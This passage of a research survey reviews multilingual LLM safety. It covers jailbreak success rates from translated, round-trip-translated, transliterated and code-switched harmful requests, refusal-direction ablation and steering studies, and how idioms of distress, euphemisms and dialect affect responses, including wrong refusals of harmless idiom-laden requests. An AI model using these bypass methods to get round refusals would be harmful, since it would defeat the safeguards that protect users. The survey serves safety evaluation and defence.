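Most studies of this problem only translate the requests, but *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) also varies the wording. It pairs 385 harmful requests from AdvBench with harmless ones of the same structure and length, written by GPT-5.4. Google Translate helped produce four versions of all 770 requests in each of 18 languages, for a total of 55,440 prompts.

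The first version is a plain translation. The second, called translationese, is translated into the other language, back into English, and into the other language again, which shifts the wording slightly. The third is a transliteration, which writes the translation in a different script, such as Chinese in Latin letters. The fourth is code-switched, with most of the sentence in English and only the words that make the request harmful in the other language.

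Ifebi and colleagues sorted the languages into four tiers by the amount of training text. The high tier has English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French, and the upper-middle tier has Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese. The lower-middle tier has Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, and the low tier has Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese. They tested three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. Software translated the answers back into English, and a classifier called WildGuard then judged them.

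With plain translations, Llama's average attack success rate rose from about 8% in the high tier to more than 70% in the lower two tiers. Llama's rate reached 100% in Yoruba, 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 97% in Zulu. Across the low tier, attack success averaged almost 80% for Llama, about 55% for Qwen and about 35% for Aya. Swahili was an outlier in its tier, at 96% on Qwen and 95% on Aya.

The other three versions produced different patterns. The table shows the attack success rates (%) given in the paper's discussion of its main results, so some combinations are missing.

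| Language and model | Plain translation | Translationese | Transliteration | Code-switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, Aya | 14 | 51 | 98 | |
| Hindi, Llama | 15 | 48 | 99 | |
| Zulu, Llama | 97 | | | 85 |
| Yoruba, Llama | 100 | | | 82 |
| Yoruba, Aya | | | 0 | 62 |
| Yoruba, Qwen | 75 | | 0 | |

Translationese had its largest effects in Korean and Hindi, where it more than tripled the rate without changing the language or script. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that the round trip makes the phrasing more natural and so harder to recognize as harmful, but repeated machine translation usually makes text less natural. The round trip may instead have made the requests slightly milder by blurring some of their harmful meaning.

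Transliteration had its strongest effect on languages that don't normally use Latin letters, reaching 97% for Chinese on Llama and 84% for Arabic on Aya. Code-switching's success rates varied least between tiers. It still worked in the low tier, with rates of 42% to 46% even in Guaraní.

Ifebi and colleagues also report a sudden drop in refusals between the upper-middle and lower-middle tiers. They classed each combination of language and rewording by whether the model mostly refused or mostly complied. Llama mostly refused in 75% of the upper-middle combinations and 31% of the lower-middle ones. Qwen went from 88% to 50%, and Aya from 75% to 31%. Each of these tiers has only 16 combinations, so Llama's drop is from 12 to 5. Four of the lower-middle combinations are in Swahili, which Deng and colleagues' cutoff would put in the low tier. Moving those four there would probably make the drop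 look more gradual.

### How many of these successes were harmful?

*Minionese* counts an answer as a successful attack whenever WildGuard doesn't label it a refusal. It first removes incoherent answers, but its filter checks only the language, characters and length, so a fluent Yoruba answer to a different question would count as a success. The measure therefore combines what Akinode and colleagues call compliance and deflection. Since models of this size often fail to identify the goal of a request in lower-resource languages, the success rates close to 100% probably include many deflections.

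In code-switched prompts, only the harmful words are in the other language, so a model that can't read them is left with a harmless English request, such as writing a letter to a certain group. If it writes a friendly letter, the study counts that as a success. This could explain why the success rates stay fairly high even in languages the models barely know. Ifebi and colleagues instead attribute the rates to mixed text disrupting how a model identifies the language, but they leave testing this to future work.

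The zero rates for transliteration also need checking. Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so transliteration should change little beyond its accents and dots, yet Qwen's rate fell from 75% to 0%. The paper lists this 0% as 38 points below Qwen's rate in English, which puts English at 38%. But it also lists transliterated Russian as 48 points below English, which would be an impossible −10%. The high rates in Korean, Hindi and Chinese are more believable because the pattern appears in all three models, but Chinese in Latin letters without tone marks is ambiguous even to a Chinese reader, so some of those answers may be deflections too.

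### What happened inside the three models

To test whether the models represented the harm internally, Ifebi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the harmful requests from their harmless counterparts using only the models' activations. They scored it by how often it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the top three tiers, the classifier scored at least 0.85 from the early layers onward, but in Yoruba and Zulu its score approached chance in the late layers.

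Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the safeguard fails differently in lower-middle-tier and low-tier languages. In the lower-middle tier, the models' harm signal is present but doesn't project far enough along the refusal direction to cross the threshold. In the low tier, the harm signal itself breaks down. In Guaraní, harmful requests were often no closer to one another than to their harmless counterparts. The refusal mechanism always responded when the signal was strong enough.

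The gap between harmful and harmless requests along the main refusal direction fits this account. It averaged 9.7 in English and 5.3 in other languages for Qwen, 6.1 and 3.8 for Aya, and 2.8 and 0.75 for Llama. The gap was close to zero in the low-resource tier for all three models. The other refusal directions tested hardly worked outside English.

They then measured the angle between the activation patterns that mark harm in English and in each other language. At 0 degrees the patterns would match, and at 90 degrees they would be unrelated. The angle was 40 to 65 degrees for languages in the high tier and 85 to 90 for those in the low tier. Some of the angle may come from the method, because a classifier that can use thousands of activations but is trained on only 770 examples can fit them in many different ways. Two classifiers trained on separate halves of the English data might also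 be a large angle apart.

The results from Aya and Llama don't fit well with the explanation that a weak harm signal prevents refusal. If it did, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. The two signals were positively correlated in Qwen (0.53) but negatively correlated in Aya (−0.79) and Llama (−0.68). Ifebi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They didn't strengthen the harm signal in a language to see whether refusals returned.

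### How much of the English signal is left?

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss in the African languages Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Its dataset, LoDNA, has two versions of each harmful question. The literal version is a machine translation that native speakers corrected. For the localized version, native speakers rewrote the question the way people in their community would ask it.

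The researchers computed the English refusal direction in the usual way and then a matching arrow for each language, from its harmful and harmless prompts. If *E* is the English arrow and *T* is the arrow for the other language, the share of the English signal that the other language retains is:

retained share = 100 × (*E* · *T*) / (*E* · *E*)

The dot means that we multiply the matching numbers in the two arrows and add up the products. The share is 100% if *T* is identical to *E*, zero if the arrows are at right angles, and negative if *T* points partly the opposite way.

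For Llama and the literal Swahili questions, *E* · *T* was 4.73 and *E* · *E* was 17.32, so the retained share was 4.73 / 17.32, or 27%. The Swahili arrow was about 59% as long as the English one and pointed about 62 degrees away from it, which left 46% of the Swahili arrow's length in the English direction. Multiplying 0.59 by 0.46 gives the same 27%.

This was by far the best result. The table shows the retained share (%) for literal and then localized questions.

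| Language | Llama | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 27.3 / 27.7 | −7.4 / −7.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |
| Twi | 5.8 / 4.9 | 3.7 / 2.4 | 8.6 / 6.6 |
| Amharic | −7.4 / −7.6 | 2.1 / 1.9 | −1.2 / 0.5 |
| Hausa | −1.6 / −3.7 | −0.6 / −2.9 | 1.0 / −2.2 |

Every other share is below 10%, and half of all shares are negative. A classifier trained on the English activations separated harmful from harmless English prompts almost perfectly, so the models had clearly learned the distinction in English.

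Oppong and colleagues, however, took the harmless English prompts from a prompt-safety dataset, the harmless Twi prompts from a collection of sentences with English translations, and the rest from versions of Aya, a multilingual collection of instructions. Each arrow therefore reflects the difference between two datasets as well as the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. If the harmless Twi sentences differ from the harmful Twi questions in topic or form, the Twi arrow will point partly toward that difference. The retained share could then be low even if the model detected the harm. *Minionese* largely avoids this problem because it pairs every harmful request with a matching harmless one.

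The English signal is also only loosely linked to behavior. Oppong and colleagues calculated how likely each model was to begin its answer with a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or *samahani* in Swahili. The average was only about 1% for both literal and localized questions, but a model can decline in other words, and there is no English figure for comparison. Hausa, which retained almost none of the English signal, had the highest chance of a standard refusal, at nearly 4%. The other three languages, including Swahili, were at about 0.2%.

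Oppong and colleagues argue that models often understand a request but fail to connect it with refusal. Their clearest example is a Swahili answer in which Mistral agrees to find a buyer for stolen goods. But according to the note beside that example, the model had only a limited understanding of the question.

### Does the wording matter, or only the language?

LoDNA suggests that the language matters much more than local phrasing. Within each language, the arrows for literal and localized questions pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996 (1 means identical direction). The shares of the English signal they retained never differed by more than 3.2 percentage points. The literal version retained slightly more in 10 of the 12 comparisons, so local phrasing may weaken the signal a little, but translation had already removed most of it.

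Part of this similarity comes from the method. Both arrows start from the same set of harmless prompts, so anything unusual about that set shifts both arrows in the same direction.

Some of the rewrites were also very small. In one Swahili pair, only the word for "fake" changed, from *bandia* to *feki*. Other rewrites changed the meaning. For example, a Hausa question about Native Americans became a question about people from India who were born in America. We can't learn much from pairs like these about true idioms, in which none of the words refers openly to the harm.

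LoDNA's rewrites made little difference, while translationese more than tripled the success rate in Korean and Hindi. The refusal threshold may explain why. In the two-number model above, which refuses at 3 or above, a small change in wording that moves a request from 3.2 to 2.8 turns a refusal into an answer. A change of the same size from 0.5 to 0.1 has no visible effect, because the model would have answered anyway.

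If this is right, local phrasing is most dangerous in languages where the safeguard usually works, but by a small margin. In a language such as Hausa, small models may be so far below the threshold that the safeguard fails however a request is phrased. Nobody has tested this directly. A test would need pairs of phrasings in many languages, and would have to measure both the projection of each request and the model's answer.

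### Is the refusal direction universal?

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) appear to contradict Oppong and colleagues. They translated harmful and harmless requests into 13 languages and found that the English refusal direction controlled refusals in nearly all of them. When they erased this direction, models complied with harmful requests in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked just as well, typically raising compliance to around 90% or more.

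Yoruba was the exception. The unmodified Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B, another small open model, cut compliance to zero in most languages but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

The two studies are compatible because Wang and colleagues tested whether the refusal direction works when someone pushes the activations along it, while Oppong and colleagues measured how far a harmful request moves the activations along it without that intervention. A model can have one refusal mechanism for all languages and still fail to trigger it in Hausa. Wang and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless requests were less clearly separated outside English, and that the harmful requests the model failed to refuse lay between the two groups.

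The two studies also used different data. Wang and colleagues computed each direction only from harmful requests that the model was inclined to refuse. Oppong and colleagues used all the harmful questions, including those that triggered no refusal, so the direction they computed may not usefully represent refusal in some languages. Most of the languages Wang and colleagues studied, such as French and Japanese, also have plenty of text.

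In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated Wang's experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages: Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia; and Tajik, which is close to Persian but written in Cyrillic. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with.

| Language | Unchanged model | English direction erased | English direction added |
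|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 99.8 | |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 99.8 | 1 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 97.7 | 41 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 99.1 | 43 |

Adding the English direction more than halved compliance in Bashkir and Tajik. The model could therefore refuse in these languages, but it rarely did so when given the requests alone.

The model behaved much the same in Belarusian as in English, perhaps because it could use what it had learned in Russian. This fits Krasnodębska and colleagues' finding that safety training carries over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. Models may be safer in a lower-resource language with a high-resource relative than the amount of text in that language suggests.

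Ivanova also computed directions from the new languages. In English, the Belarusian direction worked well, but the Bashkir one had almost no effect. Erasing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English. This suggests that it captured at least part of the refusal mechanism, although Ivanova concludes that neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction reliably controls refusals in any language.

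The layer at which researchers measure also matters. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction was at right angles to it. The Bashkir direction matched the English one best at about layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction did so at about layers 20 to 25. Oppong and colleagues measured all their retained shares at layer 16. If the signal in Hausa or Amharic peaks elsewhere, those shares are too low, but the two studies used different models, so we can't say by how much.

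*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) also tests whether the refusal mechanism is present but inactive. Adding the English refusal direction to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters made it refuse nearly all the harmful requests in Yoruba, Igala, Igbo and Hausa. A manual check found that most of the Yoruba and Igala refusals were genuine. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, most of the apparent refusals were only statements that the model was unsure about the language. Results for Arabic got worse in several of the models. Faruna doesn't report how often the large model also refused harmless requests. The smaller Llama refused all harmless requests in some languages, so the large one may have become less willing to answer any request.

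### When harm and language share the same features

If models represented harm the same way in every language, researchers could change how a model handles harm without changing the language it writes in. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features, each ideally standing for one thing. They then measured how similar the features that best predicted a harmful answer were to those that best predicted the language of the prompt.

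In Llama and Qwen, the two groups grew more alike toward the late layers, where the safety signals were strongest, but in Gemma they stayed largely separate. For Hindi, at the layers where the harm features were strongest, the similarity was 0.52 in Llama, 0.54 in Qwen and 0.04 in Gemma.

The researchers then switched off the harm features while the models answered in Hindi. All three models gave fewer harmful answers, but Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their text in Hindi, and about a fifth to a quarter of their answers became less fluent. Gemma kept writing in Hindi. In another experiment, the researchers switched off one set of Vietnamese safety features and replaced another with Chinese ones. The share of Qwen's lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points, but the share barely changed for Llama, whose Vietnamese and Chinese features were hardly related.

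English shared the fewest safety features with the other languages in the late layers of all three models. The safeguard that Llama and Qwen learned from English examples may therefore be partly specific to harmful requests in English. This would help explain why changing the language weakens the safeguard even when the model understands the request.

Wang's results for the same three models fit this pattern. Gemma complied with 7.9% of the harmful requests in Korean, compared with 29.2% for Llama and 23.4% for Qwen. Its activations separated harmful from harmless requests almost as clearly in Chinese as in English (scores of 0.28 and 0.31), while Llama's score fell from 0.50 in English to 0.23 in Chinese. But Gemma was also the safest of the three in English, so it may simply have had better safety training. Three models are too few to tell, and Upadhyaya and Sikdar's eight languages don't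 include any as poorly covered as Yoruba or Hausa.

### Do the same failures occur in larger models?

Most of these measurements come from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, because outside researchers can't read the activations of commercial models such as Claude or GPT. Larger models understand lower-resource languages better and often refuse more reliably in them. Neuwinger and colleagues tested five open models with about 20 to 70 billion parameters in Amharic, and none had an attack success rate above 10%. We therefore can't predict how a frontier model would behave from a retained share measured in a small one.

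The best commercial models answer only a few percent of translated harmful requests. This may be because their developers trained them to refuse in more languages, or because their harm signal carries over better from English. Tests of their answers alone can't show which. But the problem extends beyond small open models, since Claude Haiku 4.5 had poor results in Yoruba.

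## What happens when people speak in idioms?

A Persian speaker who regrets a mistake may talk of burning the back of their hand, which means vowing never to repeat it. A patient who became ill after stopping a medicine could use this idiom to promise a doctor that they won't stop taking it again. A model that took the words literally would explain how to treat a burn.

To learn about the vow, a model must be trained on text that contains the whole phrase, and any one idiom appears far less often than the words in it. The shortage is worse in languages with little text, because people use many idioms mainly in conversation and much of the available text is formal. Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) note in *Lost without translation* that training sets for Indian languages draw on sources such as Wikipedia and online news, which contain little of the everyday language people use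 for their feelings.

The literal reading is usually plausible too. People do burn their hands, and nothing in the sentence marks the phrase as an idiom. In one collection of 2,278 idioms from 18 languages and dialects, about 80% could also sensibly be used literally. The share ranged from none of the Vietnamese idioms to all of the Kannada and Kazakh ones.

### How well do models understand idioms?

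Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) built this collection and tested nine models on it in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*. Native speakers wrote a sentence using each idiom in its figurative sense and, where possible, another using it in its literal sense. GPT-5 drafted a short conversation for each sense, and native speakers corrected it. The models had to pick the right meaning from four options, so guessing would score 25%.

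The high-resource group was Chinese, Japanese and Russian, and the medium-resource group was Indonesian, Vietnamese and Emirati Arabic. The low-resource group had 12 languages and dialects, including Javanese, Persian, Tamil, Yoruba and Moroccan Arabic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first for figurative uses and then for literal ones.

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
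|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 / 40.2 | 99.2 / 72.1 | 94.8 / 52.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.0 / 35.2 | 97.2 / 76.8 | 86.7 / 58.9 |
| Gemma-3 (27 billion parameters) | 96.9 / 43.8 | 96.2 / 71.7 | 76.4 / 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 82.0 / 49.0 | 29.3 / 33.5 | 43.1 / 41.6 |
| Average of all nine models | 76.0 / 42.8 | 64.0 / 55.2 | 55.7 / 44.5 |

Models recognized fewer figurative meanings in the low-resource languages than in the high-resource ones. The drop was about four percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 20 for Gemma-3.

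The strongest models made far more errors when idioms were meant literally than when they were meant figuratively, the opposite of what we would expect if they read idioms word for word. When the researchers showed the idioms without context, these models mostly chose the figurative meaning, perhaps because idioms are rarely used literally in their training text. A Persian speaker who says they burned the back of their hand, and means it literally, might therefore get an answer about keeping promises.

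The literal scores may exaggerate this problem. Almheiri and colleagues asked what "the phrase" means, which invites the dictionary meaning, and they acknowledge that some literal options didn't quite fit the sentences. Still, native speakers of nine of the languages answered 94% of a sample of questions correctly, so most questions had a clear answer. On the same sample, the best commercial model for each language averaged 81% and the best open model 72%. In Yoruba, native speakers scored 96%, the best commercial model 89% and the best open model 23%, which is no better than guessing.

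Explaining a saying is harder than choosing its meaning from a list. In *WISDOM*, Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to explain, in English, proverbs from 30 languages and regional varieties. Native speakers rated the explanations of 310 proverbs on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.79, GPT-5.4 scored 0.70 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.55, while three small open models scored between 0.24 and 0.31.

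Explanations of Italian and English proverbs scored about 0.75, while explanations of Luxembourgish proverbs scored 0.43. Hindi and Kashmiri scored lowest, and many of the explanations in that group were unusable. Each language's score is based on only about ten proverbs. Hindi has far more text on the web than Kashmiri, so a lack of text can't fully explain why both came last.

A model can translate a saying well without understanding it. *A Multidialectal Dataset of Arabic Proverbs for LLM Benchmarking* (Magdy, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on proverbs from 20 varieties of Arabic. The models generally translated the proverbs well, but their explanations often missed the cultural meaning. For example, the Libyan saying "the son of a snake is a serpent" is easy to translate into English, but a listener also needs to know that it means "like father, like son" and refers only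 to bad behavior.

### Does context help?

In Almheiri and colleagues' test, models did better when an idiom appeared in a conversation than in a single sentence. In the low-resource group, average accuracy rose from 46.7% to 53.5%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 68.5% to 77.1%. The researchers wrote the answer options to fit the conversations and then reused them for the sentences, which may explain part of the gain.

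Context seems to help less when only figurative uses are counted. In another version of the test, models had to give an idiom's figurative meaning without context. In the low-resource group, GPT-5.2 scored 84.0% without context and 86.7% on figurative uses in context, while Gemma-3 scored 67.3% and 76.4%. However, the version without context told the models to look for a figurative meaning, which a patient won't do.

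When the researchers supplied the idiom's English meaning as well as the context, GPT-5.2 scored 95.6% and Gemma-3 scored 91.2%. This suggests that the models mostly didn't know the idioms, although the definition nearly gives away the answer.

Context may help models translate proverbs more than a definition does. *Proverbs Run in Pairs* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) found that the preceding lines of a film's dialogue improved translations, while an explanation of the proverb helped the larger models little. This test left out Bengali, the hardest language when proverbs were tested on their own, because film subtitles contained too few Bengali examples.

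### Idioms that don't exist

Models also invent idioms. *FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested six models on 600 items in Persian, divided equally among three tasks. The models had to supply an idiom or proverb for a given meaning, replace an English idiom with a Persian one that means the same, and judge whether fake idioms were real.

When asked for a Persian idiom about someone who feels superior to others, one model answered "a mouse in a haystack", which isn't one. The real idiom describes a special thread spun separately from the rest. One fake idiom in the third task was made by replacing the moon with the sun in a real saying, "the moon won't stay behind the clouds".

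The table shows how often each model produced an expression that doesn't exist in Persian, and how often it accepted a fake one as real (all in %).

| Model | Invented when given a meaning | Invented when translating | Accepted fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20.5 | 25.0 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 31.0 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.0 | 56.0 | 21.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0 | 62.0 | 33.3 |
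| Gemma3-27B | 39.5 | 76.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.5 | 94.0 | 20.8 |

The translation figures include word-for-word versions of the English idioms, so some of these answers are clumsy translations rather than inventions. The results for fakes are harder to interpret because this task contained no real idioms, and a model that called everything fake would have scored perfectly. Qwen3 rejected most of the fakes but found a correct equivalent for only 4.5% of the English idioms, so it probably rejected many of the fakes without knowing the real idioms. The results also depended on the wording of the question. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 3.5% of the fakes with one wording and 63% with the other. All six models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

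An interpreter who used an invented idiom, or a real idiom with the wrong meaning, would be marked for false fluency. Hosseini and colleagues counted the two separately. GPT-4.1 gave a real but wrong idiom for 19% of the meanings. When invented idioms are included, about 40% of its answers would count as errors by the interpreters' standard.

The interpreters' five categories don't cover accepting a fake idiom, because that is a failure to notice that the idiom is fake rather than a failure to speak correctly. An interpreter who hears an unfamiliar phrase can ask the speaker what it means, but a model that accepts the phrase may confidently explain it instead, much as GPT-OSS-20B did with the names of Hausa poisons.

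Models also mishandle idioms in languages with plenty of text. In a small pilot study, *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren and Holland (2025) had models translate marketing emails from English. "The cat's meow", which is high praise, became the German *Katzenjammer*, which suggests misery.

### Where misread idioms could do harm

Idioms create at least three safety problems, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. One is that someone in distress may use a local idiom that doesn't mention a symptom. Researchers have tested this directly in lower-resource languages, but only in small studies of mood and depression.

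A model may refuse a harmless request because it contains an idiom with a violent word. Researchers have measured wrong refusals in lower-resource languages, but with ordinary requests, not idioms. Someone may also hide a harmful request behind a euphemism or a code word. For lower-resource languages, we can only infer this risk from how well models understand figurative language.

### Distress that names no symptom

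Clinicians call a culture's shared expressions for suffering "idioms of distress". Karen speakers in eastern Myanmar describe depression as "the heart falls down" and anxiety as "liver is hot, heart is red", according to *Trauma and mental health of medics in eastern Myanmar’s conflict zones*. A misreading may be hard to spot when the idiom looks like an English word. *Tension and Other Idioms of Distress Among Slum Dwelling Young Men*, a study of depression in urban Bangladesh, lists "tension" as an idiom that overlaps with sadness, hopelessness and worry. A model could mistake it for everyday stress, much as *intoxicado* was misread in the Ramirez case.

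In rural Mali, people speak of *dusukasi*, literally "a crying heart". Participants in *Dusukasi*, a study about women during pregnancy and after birth, described it as the peak of mental distress. They distinguished feeling *dusukasi*, a normal sadness about something that has happened, from having it, which is serious. A young health worker described the serious form as a weak body, a headache, constant worry and a wish to be alone.

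Suppose that a new mother tells a chatbot that she has *dusukasi*. The table gives an invented example of where each reading could lead.

| | Literal reading | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| What the model concludes | She is sad and has been crying. | She may be seriously unwell. |
| What it asks | What has upset her? | How long has this lasted? Can she sleep, work and be with other people? Has she thought of harming herself or the baby? |
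| What it advises | Rest, talk to a friend and give it time. | See a health worker soon, or get help at once if she has thought of harming herself or the baby. |

The advice in the middle column sounds kind, and nothing in it would alert her to a mistake. Translating the idiom into English wouldn't help much, because "my heart is crying" also sounds like passing sadness. A model that treated every mention of *dusukasi* as an illness would be wrong too, since the milder form is an ordinary reaction to a bad event.

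Other idioms refer to the body and the mind at once. *Culture, Ageing and the Construction of Pain* describes a study of Punjabi communities in Bedford, England, where people used "sinking heart" for sensations in the chest and also for distress, such as longing for absent relatives. *Understanding Depression Symptom Heterogeneity in South Asian Minority Groups*, a review, reports that Punjabi speakers see the physical and psychological sides as connected. A model that reads the phrase only as sadness could miss a heart problem. This is a realistic concern because the strongest models tend to interpret idioms figuratively. A safe answer would include questions about both physical symptoms and distress.

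### Can models recognize these idioms?

Shivaprakash and colleagues tested whether language models can tell moods apart in 247 phrases from 11 languages spoken in India. Mental health professionals supplied most of them by writing down how patients describe their mood over the past two weeks. The phrases covered depression, ordinary mood, elated mania and irritable mania. One Kannada phrase, *thale tumba bisi agutte*, means that the speaker gets very worked up, but its literal meaning, roughly "the head gets very hot", would suggest a fever.

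The researchers used embedding models, which turn phrases into lists of numbers that are similar when the phrases have similar meanings. A program then sorted the lists into four groups, and the researchers checked whether the groups matched the four moods. With IndicBERT, a model built for Indian languages, 31% of the phrases in Indian scripts ended up in the right group, compared with the 30% that labelling every phrase "depression" would have scored.

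A Google embedding model did no better with the original phrases. It reached 81% when psychiatrists translated the phrases into English, and 80% when Gemini 2.5 Pro translated them.

Shivaprakash and colleagues conclude that current models can't meaningfully represent moods expressed in Indian languages, but the program that grouped the phrases may have sorted them by language rather than mood. In the published examples, it put every Hindi and Bengali phrase in the depression group, including a Hindi one that means "I'm very happy", and every Kannada and Tamil phrase in the ordinary-mood group, including a Tamil one that means "my heart hurts so much". Translating the phrases into English removes the differences between languages, which leaves mood as the main thing to sort by.

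The phrases in Indian scripts also contained errors. Software had converted them from Latin letters, and it often turned the Hindi *mann* ("mind") into a word for "respect".

The 80% result is more informative about chatbots because Gemini 2.5 Pro is a chat model, and it couldn't have translated the phrases so well without recovering most of their emotional meaning. The result is weaker evidence about true idioms, since many of the phrases are plain statements such as "my mood is bad".

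*Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues, 2026) studies answers that contain idioms such as "my head dey heavy", which can mean low energy or mental fatigue. The researchers recorded 432 spoken answers from young Nigerians, and a team of psychologists, linguists and native speakers explained the idioms and scored each answer for symptoms of depression. The researchers then trained three models on most of this material and tested them on the rest. GPT-4.1 gave the right score 94.5% of the time, and two small models were right 82.7% and 71.8% of the time.

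The test had only 42 answers, and none of these percentages matches a whole number of answers, so they are approximate at best. The researchers also report no results for the models before training, so we can't tell how often an ordinary chatbot misreads these idioms or how much the training helped.

The models also had to respond correctly when someone mentioned self-harm. GPT-4.1 did so every time and the smallest model 82% of the time, but the paper doesn't report how many such cases there were. The researchers gave the models explicit rules for handling a crisis, which an ordinary chatbot may not have.

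Other studies of suicide risk offer little evidence about lower-resource languages. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) found that models could handle explicit statements about suicide but struggled with hints. *Between Help and Harm*, a study of how models respond to mental health crises, covered only English expressions. A model that misses hints in a language it handles well will probably miss them in an unfamiliar idiom, but none of these studies tested that. *The humanitarian AI paradox* warns that such mistakes could lead to a wrong referral or none, which is a reasonable expectation but not a measured result.

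### Harmless idioms with violent words

English idioms such as "kill time" and "kill two birds with one stone" appear so often in training data that a model is unlikely to object to them. In another language, the model might have learned the word for "kill" but not the idiom, and refuse a harmless request.

If so, the risk should be highest in languages that a model has only partly learned. Violent words are more common than the idioms that contain them, so a model will usually learn the words first. A model that has learned neither is more likely to give a confused answer than to refuse.

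The nearest evidence comes from harmless requests that look like harmful ones. Akinode and colleagues, for example, paired a harmless request for a guide to getting "an edge" in online exams with a harmful request for a guide to cheating in them. In their test, GPT-5.2 wrongly refused the harmless requests more often in English than in the African languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* found that models often kept answering harmless requests in lower-resource languages while refusing fewer harmful ones.

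Wrong refusals may therefore be less common in lower-resource languages than in English, because the safeguards there are weaker. Larger tests are now available. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) has 8,400 harmless prompts that look toxic, in seven languages, and Neuwinger and colleagues measured wrong refusals in languages that include Amharic. To isolate the effect of idioms, researchers would need pairs of harmless requests that mean the same thing, one with a violent idiom and one in plain words.

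A wrong refusal matters most when the speaker needs help. One Hindi phrase that Shivaprakash and colleagues collected means that the speaker is going to beat someone today. It was given in answer to a question about how people with irritable mania describe their mood. A model that treated it only as a threat might end the conversation, when it should ask whether anyone is in danger and how the speaker has been sleeping and feeling.

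### Euphemism and coded speech

A euphemism replaces a blunt word with a milder one, and a code word replaces it with one that outsiders won't recognize. If the model hasn't learned the expression, it will probably answer the literal question without giving the person anything harmful. The danger arises when the model interprets the expression correctly but the safeguard isn't triggered. Some services also use a guard model, a separate program that checks requests and answers for harm. Guard models are often smaller than the models they protect, so they may recognize fewer local expressions.

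Chafik and colleagues' results make such a gap plausible, because the best large model scored 0.79 at explaining proverbs and the best small model scored 0.31. But the test covered proverbs rather than code words, and none of the small models was a guard model.

The closest direct evidence comes from Turkish, which has far more text than most of the languages in this section. Chafik and colleagues cite a 2026 study of Turkish and English euphemisms by Biyik and colleagues, which found that a model didn't reliably apply what it had learned in one language to the other, even when the meanings were similar.

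Coded speech is hard to test because the expressions belong to particular groups and change over time, so a list can soon be out of date. Developers can't simply block the expressions either, because many are ordinary words with innocent meanings, and a filter would mostly stop people who meant no harm.

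## Do politeness, dialect and mixed speech change how a model responds?

Register can change nearly every word of a message, while an idiom affects only a few. A patient may write respectfully or casually, in the standard language or a dialect, or in two languages at once. Most models in the tests so far were less safe in Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin than in English, while results for Arabic dialects vary by model. Politeness has had weaker effects on safety than dialect. Mixing in English can make responses safer or less safe, depending on which words are in English.

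### Politeness and honorifics

Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, tested whether a user's tone changes the quality of a model's answers. They built PLUM, a set of 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish on subjects such as science and history. The prompts came in five tones, from "I am sorry to bother you" to open condescension. Five models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered each prompt three times, once with no earlier conversation, once after a polite conversation and once after a rude one, for 22,500 answers in total. Software scored every answer from 0 to 1 on eight qualities, such as coherence and clarity. The table averages the five models' overall scores.

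| Tone of the prompt | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.595 | 0.511 | 0.503 |
| Deferential | 0.598 | 0.547 | 0.522 |
| Bare command | 0.628 | 0.530 | 0.544 |
| Blunt challenge | 0.599 | 0.517 | 0.589 |
| Condescending | 0.609 | 0.503 | 0.552 |

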